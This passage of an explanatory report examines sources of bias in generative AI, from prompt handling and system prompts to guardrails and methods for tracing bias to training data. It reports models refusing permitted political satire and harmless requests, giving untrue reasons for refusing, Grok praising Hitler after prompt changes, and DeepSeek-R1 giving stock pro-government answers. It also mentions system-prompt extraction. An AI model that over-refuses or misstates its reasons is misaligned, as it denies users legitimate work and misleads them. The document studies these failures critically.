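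The exact wording matters even among vague prompts. After both corrections, amplification was 1.11 points for occupation prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A single average for a model therefore hides large differences between prompts, and a developer who tests only one prompt could get widely different results depending on which one they choose.

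The newer image models that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained without prompts shifted clear-cut attributes by less than a point on average. These models had no text encoder and no prompt for guidance to exaggerate. Their small shifts suggest that learning to imitate pictures adds little bias in itself, and that the handling of the prompt is a more likely source of the larger shifts. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is only suggestive, because the models also differ in training data, size and the variety of pictures they can produce.

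## Controls at the time of use: hidden instructions, prompt rewriting and filters

A company can change how a product handles prompts without retraining the model. It can add its own text to the user's request, reword the request, and check or replace the answer before anyone reads it. The table lists four controls in the order they usually act.

| Control | What goes in | What comes out | Who can see it |
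|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions and the user's request | One combined input for the model | The company, and users only if it publishes the text or someone extracts it |
| Prompt rewriting | The user's request | A longer or altered request | The company; the user often sees only the picture |
| Refusal by the model | The combined input | An apology, an evasion or a stock answer | The user sees the refusal but not its cause |
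| Guardrail or word list | A prompt or a finished answer | A verdict, which the company uses to pass, block or replace the text | The company; the user may notice that an answer is missing |

*Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* contrasts this with social media, where people can usually see that a platform has removed a post. The paper points out that a chatbot usually still replies, so its users may not realise that moderation has taken place.

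### System prompts

A system prompt is ordinary text, such as "be concise" or "do not give medical advice". *Position is Power* (2025) explains that these instructions take precedence over the user's, and that other companies building on a model can only add to its developer's instructions. A travel agency's chatbot may therefore follow developer instructions that the agency has never read, as well as the agency's own.

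According to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), companies generally keep system prompts private, and most platforms instruct their models to conceal them. Researchers have extracted some from running products and found statements about the assistant's identity, values, safety rules and style. Models don't always follow these statements, so a leaked prompt is only a rough guide to how a product will behave.

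The best-documented case of a system prompt changing political output involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In early 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as top spreaders of misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes an xAI cofounder who blamed a new employee for making the change without asking.

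On 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

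xAI made the July changes itself. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that some media information was biased. In the days that followed, for example, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

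On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI tested Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible, and the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces its findings. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat hate speech already in the thread. Willison noticed that the first of these lines was missing from xAI's published prompts.

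xAI's explanation places the cause outside the weights, but it doesn't clear the model entirely. The instructions asked for bluntness and a matching tone, and the model turned them into praise for Hitler.

New York Times reporters tested the effect of the instructions more systematically, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. They put 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with a prompt from May but named the left with one from July.

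The instructions shifted Grok's answers, though not always in the intended direction. By 11 July, more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

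Companies also use system prompts to correct behaviour that comes from the model. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but should match the company's. xAI changed the system prompt to correct this.

### Prompt rewriting and Google's Gemini

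Prompt rewriting can add cultural stereotypes, as the experiment by Urman and colleagues described in the first section showed. A company can also use rewriting to counteract a skew in the image model.

Take the invented model from the first section, in which 15% of the doctors are women. Suppose a rewriter adds "a woman" to 41% of requests that leave gender open, and the image model always follows the added words. The share of women becomes

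0.41 + 0.59 × 0.15 ≈ 0.50

The pictures are now evenly split between women and men. But if the same rule applies to "a German soldier in 1943", and the model would otherwise have drawn only men, 41% of the soldiers will be women. A rule that corrects the first kind of request makes the second inaccurate because the right mix of women and men depends on the reference used for each request.

Google's Gemini app made this kind of mistake in February 2024, when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because its users are all over the world. But its tuning failed to exclude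 requests for which a range was plainly wrong, such as those that named an ethnicity or a historical setting.

Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, doesn't say what the "tuning" consisted of. It could have been further training, a hidden instruction, prompt rewriting or some combination of these. Each of these methods could have produced the pictures, so it isn't possible to tell from the pictures alone what Google did.

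He also says that, over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

### Refusals of political requests

Refusals can introduce bias even if every answer the model gives is fair. If a chatbot will write a satirical poem about one president but not another, it helps the first president's critics more than the second's.

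The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funded but doesn't control. Its researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

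They put seven requests about each target to ten models, five times each, and collected 13,524 answers. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia. Two of the seven were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these critical requests when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one, but refusal rates differed greatly between models.

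| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan was an exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of all ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models are best ignored because they contradict the totals it gives elsewhere.

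The models' stated reasons for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and one refusal cited a rule that covered any political figure in any country. Yet it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts for each. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused, and that users may take it for a statement of company policy.

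The pattern was different for requests for opinions, which the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. The advice against protest may reflect the risk of protesting rather than sympathy for restrictive governments. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places.

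Risk could also explain some of the refusals to make flyers, since handing out a flyer against the king is far more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. It is a weaker explanation for refusing limericks, which had lower refusal rates. With only five places in each group, the study can't separate the effect of the laws from other differences between places such as China and Chile. The Board lists training data, later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but doesn't claim to know the cause. Companies have released newer models since the study.

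### Censorship in the app and in the weights

The Board's researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Someone using a company's own app may face additional restrictions.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has both kinds. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor prompts and answers in the official app. These filters can interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Because DeepSeek published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the filters and see how it answers.

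Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this in *R1dacted* and found that much of the censorship remained. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped that step. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. In the other 2.7% it refused to answer.

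They first used an existing set of prompts about topics sensitive in China, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, such as hacking methods, so a refusal revealed little about politics.

Naseh and colleagues found that another Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, censored very little when they ran it themselves but a great deal in Alibaba's web chat, so most of its restrictions were in the app. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive prompts about Taiwan sent to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned a server error instead of an answer, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model.

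How censored a model's answers are can also depend on the language of the prompt. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports another NIST test, in which DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models. An audit in English alone would therefore have understated the problem for people who use these models in Chinese.

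Outsiders can't run this comparison between the app and the bare model if the model's weights are secret. They see an answer or a refusal, and either could have come from the weights or from a filter.

### What guardrails flag

A guardrail is a separate model that reads a whole text and returns a label, "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category such as privacy or weapons. Its developer defines the categories and trains it on labelled examples. In principle, a guardrail can distinguish a medical article from pornography, which a word list can't.

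*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guardrails with four pretraining filters, which developers use to clean a dataset before training. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came with an academic safety test. Two of the filters were the word lists discussed earlier, C4's mainly sexual list and the Hatebase list of slurs. The other two were toxicity classifiers, HateBERT and one from the Dolma dataset.

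The researchers identified English sentences in Common Crawl that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a person listed in Wikidata. They then recorded the share of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
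| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and flagged women more often than men. Of the four filters, only C4's word list showed gaps of that size. Qwen3Guard flagged non-binary people more often than men, while MD-Judge flagged them less often.

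The differences between world regions were larger still. The table shows seven of the ten regions with enough sentences to analyse.

| Region mentioned | C4's word list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Northern America | 64.7% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 61.5% |
| Northern Europe | 49.2% | 11.5% | 28.9% | 41.3% |
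| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Southern Asia | 43.4% | 25.8% | 23.1% | 32.1% |
| Western Asia | 34.6% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 38.7% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary text. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. That description can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%, and they would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged at least once. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail called between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe. The comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

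Even the comparisons don't show that the identity words trigger the guardrails, because the sentences about each group came from different pages and said different things. C4's list flags 99.3% of sentences that mention Central America, presumably because of sexual terms rather than the nationality. Many may come from pornographic sites that advertise women by nationality. A better test would change only the identity word in a sentence and check whether the result changed. If it didn't, the guardrail would be treating the groups alike, although people who searched for text about Central Americans would still find less of it.

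The guardrails also disagree with one another. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at 0.604, but Llama-Guard agreed with them at only 0.340 and 0.301, respectively. A company that replaced Llama-Guard with either of the others would block noticeably different text. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed with C4's word list at about 0.5, better than either agreed with Llama-Guard, even though they can take context into account and the list ignores it.

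### What the annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason, given for 76 sentences, was that the sentence contained practical information. One of these sentences, which described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, was flagged as toxic by the Dolma classifier and labelled controversial under "unethical acts" by Qwen3Guard. The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences for expressing a political viewpoint.

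Those two percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be the hard cases. They also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, although Alibaba introduced it for text whose safety depends on the setting. The two students agreed on 85% of their judgments, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both kept most sentences. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

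The students also decided whether a document should stay in a collection, while a guardrail checks whether a chatbot should send a piece of text to a user. An advertisement for cannabis sweets may be worth keeping in a training set of billions of pages and still be a poor answer to a teenager. And the students judged single sentences, without the surrounding page or the conversation that a guardrail would normally process.

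### Correcting outputs towards a target

Guardrails check one text at a time, so they can't detect that nine in ten engineers in a model's outputs are men. Post-hoc correction works on a series of outputs and discards some until the rest match a chosen distribution.

Buda and colleagues give the example of a model that draws men in 75% of its pictures of engineers. In 20 pictures, it will typically draw 15 men and 5 women, so a company that wants an even split has to discard 10 of the pictures of men. If women are under-represented, the number of pictures left is the number of pictures of women divided by the target share of women. The next table applies this formula to 100 pictures from the invented model that draws 15% of doctors as women.

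| Target | Share of women | Pictures kept | Pictures discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the training images | 30% | 50 | 50 |
| Match the workforce | 45% | 33 | 67 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 | 70 |

The logic that Buda and colleagues propose can check whether a series of pictures still meets a target distribution, estimate whether the finished series will, and calculate how many pictures must be removed. The arithmetic works for any target, so it can't determine which one is right. Someone has to choose the target beforehand, and choose separately for "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943."

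The estimate also assumes that the model is equally likely to draw a man or a woman. Suppose a company wants three men and three women in six pictures, and the first four are evenly split. The last two can turn out in four ways (man-man, man-woman, woman-man and woman-woman). Two of these give the desired result, so Buda and colleagues put the probability at one half. But if the model draws men 75% of the time, the probability is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%, and the company will need to discard pictures more often.

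Many users ask for only one picture, which can't be balanced on its own. To balance pictures across users, the company would have to keep a running count and replace one person's picture because of what others had received. It would also need a classifier to label the people in the pictures, and errors in its labels would carry over into the corrected distribution.

### Why companies still use guardrails

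Some outputs are harmful enough to justify blocking a lot of harmless text along with them. Naseh and colleagues list material that all major models refuse to produce, including instructions for making explosives, methods of suicide and sexual content involving children. Training a model to refuse doesn't always work, and a guardrail can catch outputs that the training fails to prevent. It also lets a company respond to a new problem without retraining the model, which Buda and colleagues note is expensive.

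Guardrails check for content that word lists and toxicity classifiers weren't built to find. Of the sentences that passed all four filters but were labelled unsafe by Llama-Guard, about a third fell in its privacy category and another 6.7% concerned weapons capable of mass harm. Stranisci and colleagues didn't check how many of those labels were correct. In one example, an annotator agreed with all three guardrails that an advertisement for sexual webcam shows was unsafe, though every filter had passed it.

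A guardrail can be worth using even if most of the answers it blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers are dangerous, and a guardrail blocks 95 of them but also 2% of the harmless ones. It will block 1,998 harmless answers, which is more than 95% of everything it blocks. A company might reasonably accept that to stop 95 sets of instructions for making explosives.

The rarity of dangerous answers doesn't justify a higher error rate for some groups. If a guardrail wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers about transgender people and 2% of those about everyone else, transgender users asking about their own lives would lose harmless answers 1.5 times as often as other people asking about theirs. Raising the threshold for every topic would reduce that loss, but it would also let through more dangerous answers. A company can avoid some of this trade-off by setting a strict threshold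 for explosives and looser ones for sex and health. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label also lets companies adjust how strict the filter is, so a medical service could allow the sentence about warts and a children's app could block it.

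## Tracing a biased output to its source

A picture of a male doctor looks the same whether the dataset, the tuning, the sampling settings or a hidden rewrite of the prompt made a male doctor the likely result. To find the cause, an investigator has to examine the system that produced the picture, or change part of it and see whether the skew changes. Which methods are possible depends on the investigator's access to the system, and most people can only test outputs. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

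| Method | Access it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs | Use of the product | Whether a skew exists, and which details of a prompt affect it |
| Switching a control off | The weights, or an interface without the control | What the control adds or hides |
| Comparing checkpoints | The pretrained model and later versions of it | When in training a skew appeared |
| Searching the dataset | The whole dataset, or an index of it | Whether the model had similar material to learn from |
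| Estimating influence | The weights and the dataset | Which examples probably made an output more likely |
| Retraining with one change | Checkpoints, the data in its original order, the training code and a lot of computing power | Whether that change alters the output |

### Testing outputs only

A tester without special access can change one detail of a prompt and compare the answers. Jain and Jain (2023), in *Generative AI in Writing Research Papers*, had an older OpenAI model complete a scientist's sentence about the biggest limitation of their research. The model wrote about the limits of brain-scanning tools when the scientist was from Harvard, and about a lack of funding and equipment when the scientist was from the Indian Institute of Technology.

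The affiliation triggered the difference, but the test can't show whether the model learned the association from web pages or from raters. Jain and Jain ask whether bias in a closed model's output is attributable to the model or to the user who wrote the prompt. In their example, both contributed, because the model applied a stereotype to an affiliation the user had supplied.

Comparisons between companies' models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in so many ways. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models from different regions give different assessments of political figures. A developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and according to the paper, outsiders can hardly separate these influences. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes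 between bias that a model inherits from its data and restrictions a government requires, though either could produce the same flattering answer about a government.

### Comparing versions of one system

An investigator who can remove a control and repeat the same prompts can attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that control. Naseh and colleagues did this by running DeepSeek-R1 without the company's app, and found that much of the censorship remained.

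Researchers can make the same comparison between checkpoints saved during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved checkpoints while tuning Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 contested topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning and depended on the training examples. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

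Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training usually changes little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. That seems too strong given some of their own results, since one preference method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points.

A skew that appears during tuning may originate in pretraining, if the tuning only brings out a tendency the model already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping tuning datasets between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model on its own usual examples and on the other's, three times per combination. They scored every tuned model on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".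 Most of these aren't biases between groups, though the set includes stereotyping.

The tuned models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data 0.028. Both numbers are small, so the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the model's design.

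Other biases seem to come mostly from tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models' tendency to follow a misleading cue in the prompt, such as an answer the user suggests. Pretrained models almost never followed such cues. Tuning made the corresponding pattern in the models' internal activity three to five times stronger.

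The paper also notes that comparing the pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 could miss part of what tuning contributed. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier, already tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, so the "pretrained" model had already learned from tuned models.

### Searching the dataset for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches everything a model was trained on for passages that match its answer word for word. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For the largest of them, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search works in five steps:

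1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear verbatim in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, judged by how rare their words are.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the prompt and answer.

The whole search takes about four and a half seconds, because the tool looks up phrases in a sorted index, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

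A match proves that the model could have learned from the passage, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the passage caused the answer. This is a serious limitation when tracing bias. If a model writes "the doctor said he would call", the search may find those words in many documents, but a balanced model would sometimes write the same sentence. The bias is in how often the model writes "he", which no single passage can show.

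The search also fails when the model rewords a passage it learned from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source first. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

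### Counting associations in the dataset

Bias concerns frequencies, so counting patterns in the training data often reveals more than searching it for matches to a particular output. For example, an investigator can compare how often women appear with each occupation in the data and in the model's output.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in almost all of a dataset of 400 million pictures, where earlier studies had labelled only parts. Their software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, in 107 million pictures, and labelled each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions used the word, leaving out pictures that showed both women and men.

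They then measured the same associations in models. They generated pictures of each kind of person with two early versions of Stable Diffusion and counted the women. A straight-line fit from the dataset's shares of women accounted for 63–64% of the variation in the models' shares. For CLIP, they measured whether the model rated each word as closer to pictures of women or of men, and the fit accounted for 57–71% of the variation, depending on the test pictures. Results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

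Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in the models. This is the share of the variation in the models' output that a straight-line fit to the data accounts for, not the share of the bias that the data causes. If a model doubled every departure from an even split, 40% women in the data would become 30% in the output, and 60% would become 70%. The points would fall on a straight line and the fit would account for 100% of the variation, even though the model had amplified every skew. The unexplained third isn't necessarily caused by the model either, because some of it may come from indirect associations in the data, such as a job title that often appears near another word associated with men.

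The Stable Diffusion result is also limited because those versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which is larger than the dataset Girrbach and colleagues studied. They assumed that the two datasets had similar associations.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used the same approach for political views in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training datasets and estimated the balance of opinion in each on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They then collected 2,160 answers from each model to each of 239 policy statements. Across seven pairs of a model and its dataset, the average correlation between the opinions in the data and the model's answers was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

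Each of these high correlations rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also correlated almost perfectly with one another, at an average of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen nearly as well as the one it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and doesn't show that changing the data would change the views in the model's output.

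### Estimating the influence of single examples

Influence functions are meant to get closer to causes. They estimate how an output's probability would change if one example had been missing from training, without the cost of training the model again:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g is a gradient, a list of numbers describing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a piece of text. If the gradients for the output and the example point in similar directions, learning the example probably made the output more likely. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and the formula uses it to estimate how far the weights would have moved. H is far too big to compute for a large model, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ran until the error could fall no further, which is rarely true.

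Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the method finds the right training examples. They trained small language models on text with and without a grammatical pattern or fact. They selected test items that only the model with the full data got right, so they knew which sentences were responsible. For each item, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores.

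The best version of the method did well on sentences such as "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30% for "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%, and at most 35% for facts such as the capital of France. Many high-scoring sentences without the pattern were still relevant. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

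*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version of the method to trace a tuned model's stereotyped answer back to examples in its pretraining data. This was a single demonstration, and nobody retrained the model without those examples to check the result.

A stereotype may also be hard to trace to individual training examples. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pictures of doctors, of which 7,000 show men and 3,000 show women. Removing one picture of a man raises the share of women from 30% to 30.003%. Each of the 7,000 pictures has about the same small influence, so a list of the ten most influential would be close to arbitrary. Sindlinger and colleagues note that measures based on removing one example tend to miss the effects of groups of examples.

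Different attribution methods can also trace the same output to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company that wanted to blame its data supplier, for example, could try several methods and publish only the result that implicates the supplier.

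### Retraining with one thing changed

Retraining gives the most direct evidence of where a bias comes from. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They counted a model as biased if it did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the job.

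The researchers went back to an early checkpoint and found the documents that came next in training and mentioned the jobs in question. They changed "he" to "she" for jobs stereotyped as male and did the reverse for jobs stereotyped as female. They then repeated that stretch of training with everything else the same, including the order of the documents. The gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences shrank in both models and for both kinds of job, which shows that the pronouns in those documents were a cause of the bias.

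The experiment covered only 500 training steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger one, both early in training, so the effect on a finished model could differ. Nadkarni and colleagues also stress that a cause they identify may not be the only one. In a parallel experiment on facts, they removed from one stretch of training every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. The models' accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above that of a simple guessing rule, so they must have learned much of this knowledge from other documents.

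Even exact repeats of the same training run produced slightly different models because the work was spread across processors in slightly different ways. An investigator therefore has to train each version several times to distinguish the effect of a change from this noise.

All this takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to check influence scores by retraining, although they worked with a tiny fraction of the text used to train a commercial model. Almost no one could retrain a leading commercial model from scratch to test one suspicion.

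Investigators can get part of the way with a closed model by combining methods. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, suspected that Chinese state media makes chatbots more favourable to China's government. They couldn't see the training data of commercial models, so they built the case in steps:

1. They searched CulturaX, an open dataset, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the figure was as high as 24%.
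2. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of them correctly, which suggests that they had trained on such text.
3. They gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when compared with the original model in Chinese.
4. They asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

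Every step has an alternative explanation. For example, documents used at the end of training may affect a model more than the same documents mixed in with billions of others. But Waight and colleagues also found the pattern across 37 countries, with models more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. All of these results would be unlikely to point the same way if state media had no effect.

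### Why the causes don't add up

Even with full access and perfect measurements, an investigator may not be able to say how much of a bias each stage caused. In another invented example, women appear in 30% of an image model's training pictures of doctors. Pretraining copies this share exactly, tuning halves the odds that a generated doctor is a woman, and the sampling settings square those odds, as halving the temperature would. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.429.

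| Tuning | Sampling | Odds of a woman | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without | Without | 0.429 | 30% |
| With | Without | 0.214 | 17.6% |
| Without | With | 0.184 | 15.5% |
| With | With | 0.046 | 4.4% |

Tuning alone lowers the share of women by 12.4 points, and sampling alone lowers it by 14.5. Together they lower it by 25.6 points, which is less than the 26.9-point sum of the separate drops.

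The mismatch arises from how tuning and sampling interact, not from measurement error. Sampling squares the odds it receives, so its effect depends on what tuning has already done. Tuning accounts for 12.4 points of the total if the investigator adds it first, but only about 11 if sampling is already in place. Averaging over the two orders gives shares that add up to the total, but this is a convention, and someone else could reasonably choose another.

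How the joint effect compares with the separate effects also depends on the scale. It is slightly smaller than their sum in percentage points, but much larger than expected in odds. Tuning alone divides the odds by 2, and sampling alone divides them by about 2.3. If the effects were independent, the two together would divide the odds by about 4.7, but they divide them by 9.3.

The amount of bias attributed to the dataset depends on what the output is compared with. This calculation compares it with the training pictures, so it attributes none of the bias to the dataset. If the comparison were with a workforce in which 45% of doctors are women, the dataset would account for another 15 percentage points.

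In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each stage of training by how differently the finished model would have behaved without that stage's updates. They estimate this without retraining, by adding up the approximate effects of the stage's individual steps. In the invented model, women's share would be about 11 points higher without tuning. But because the method adds effects, its score for two stages together is always the sum of their separate scores, so it would miss the kind of interaction in the table. Zhang, Du and colleagues don't regard the scores as definitive evidence of fault.

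### When a correction hides the causes

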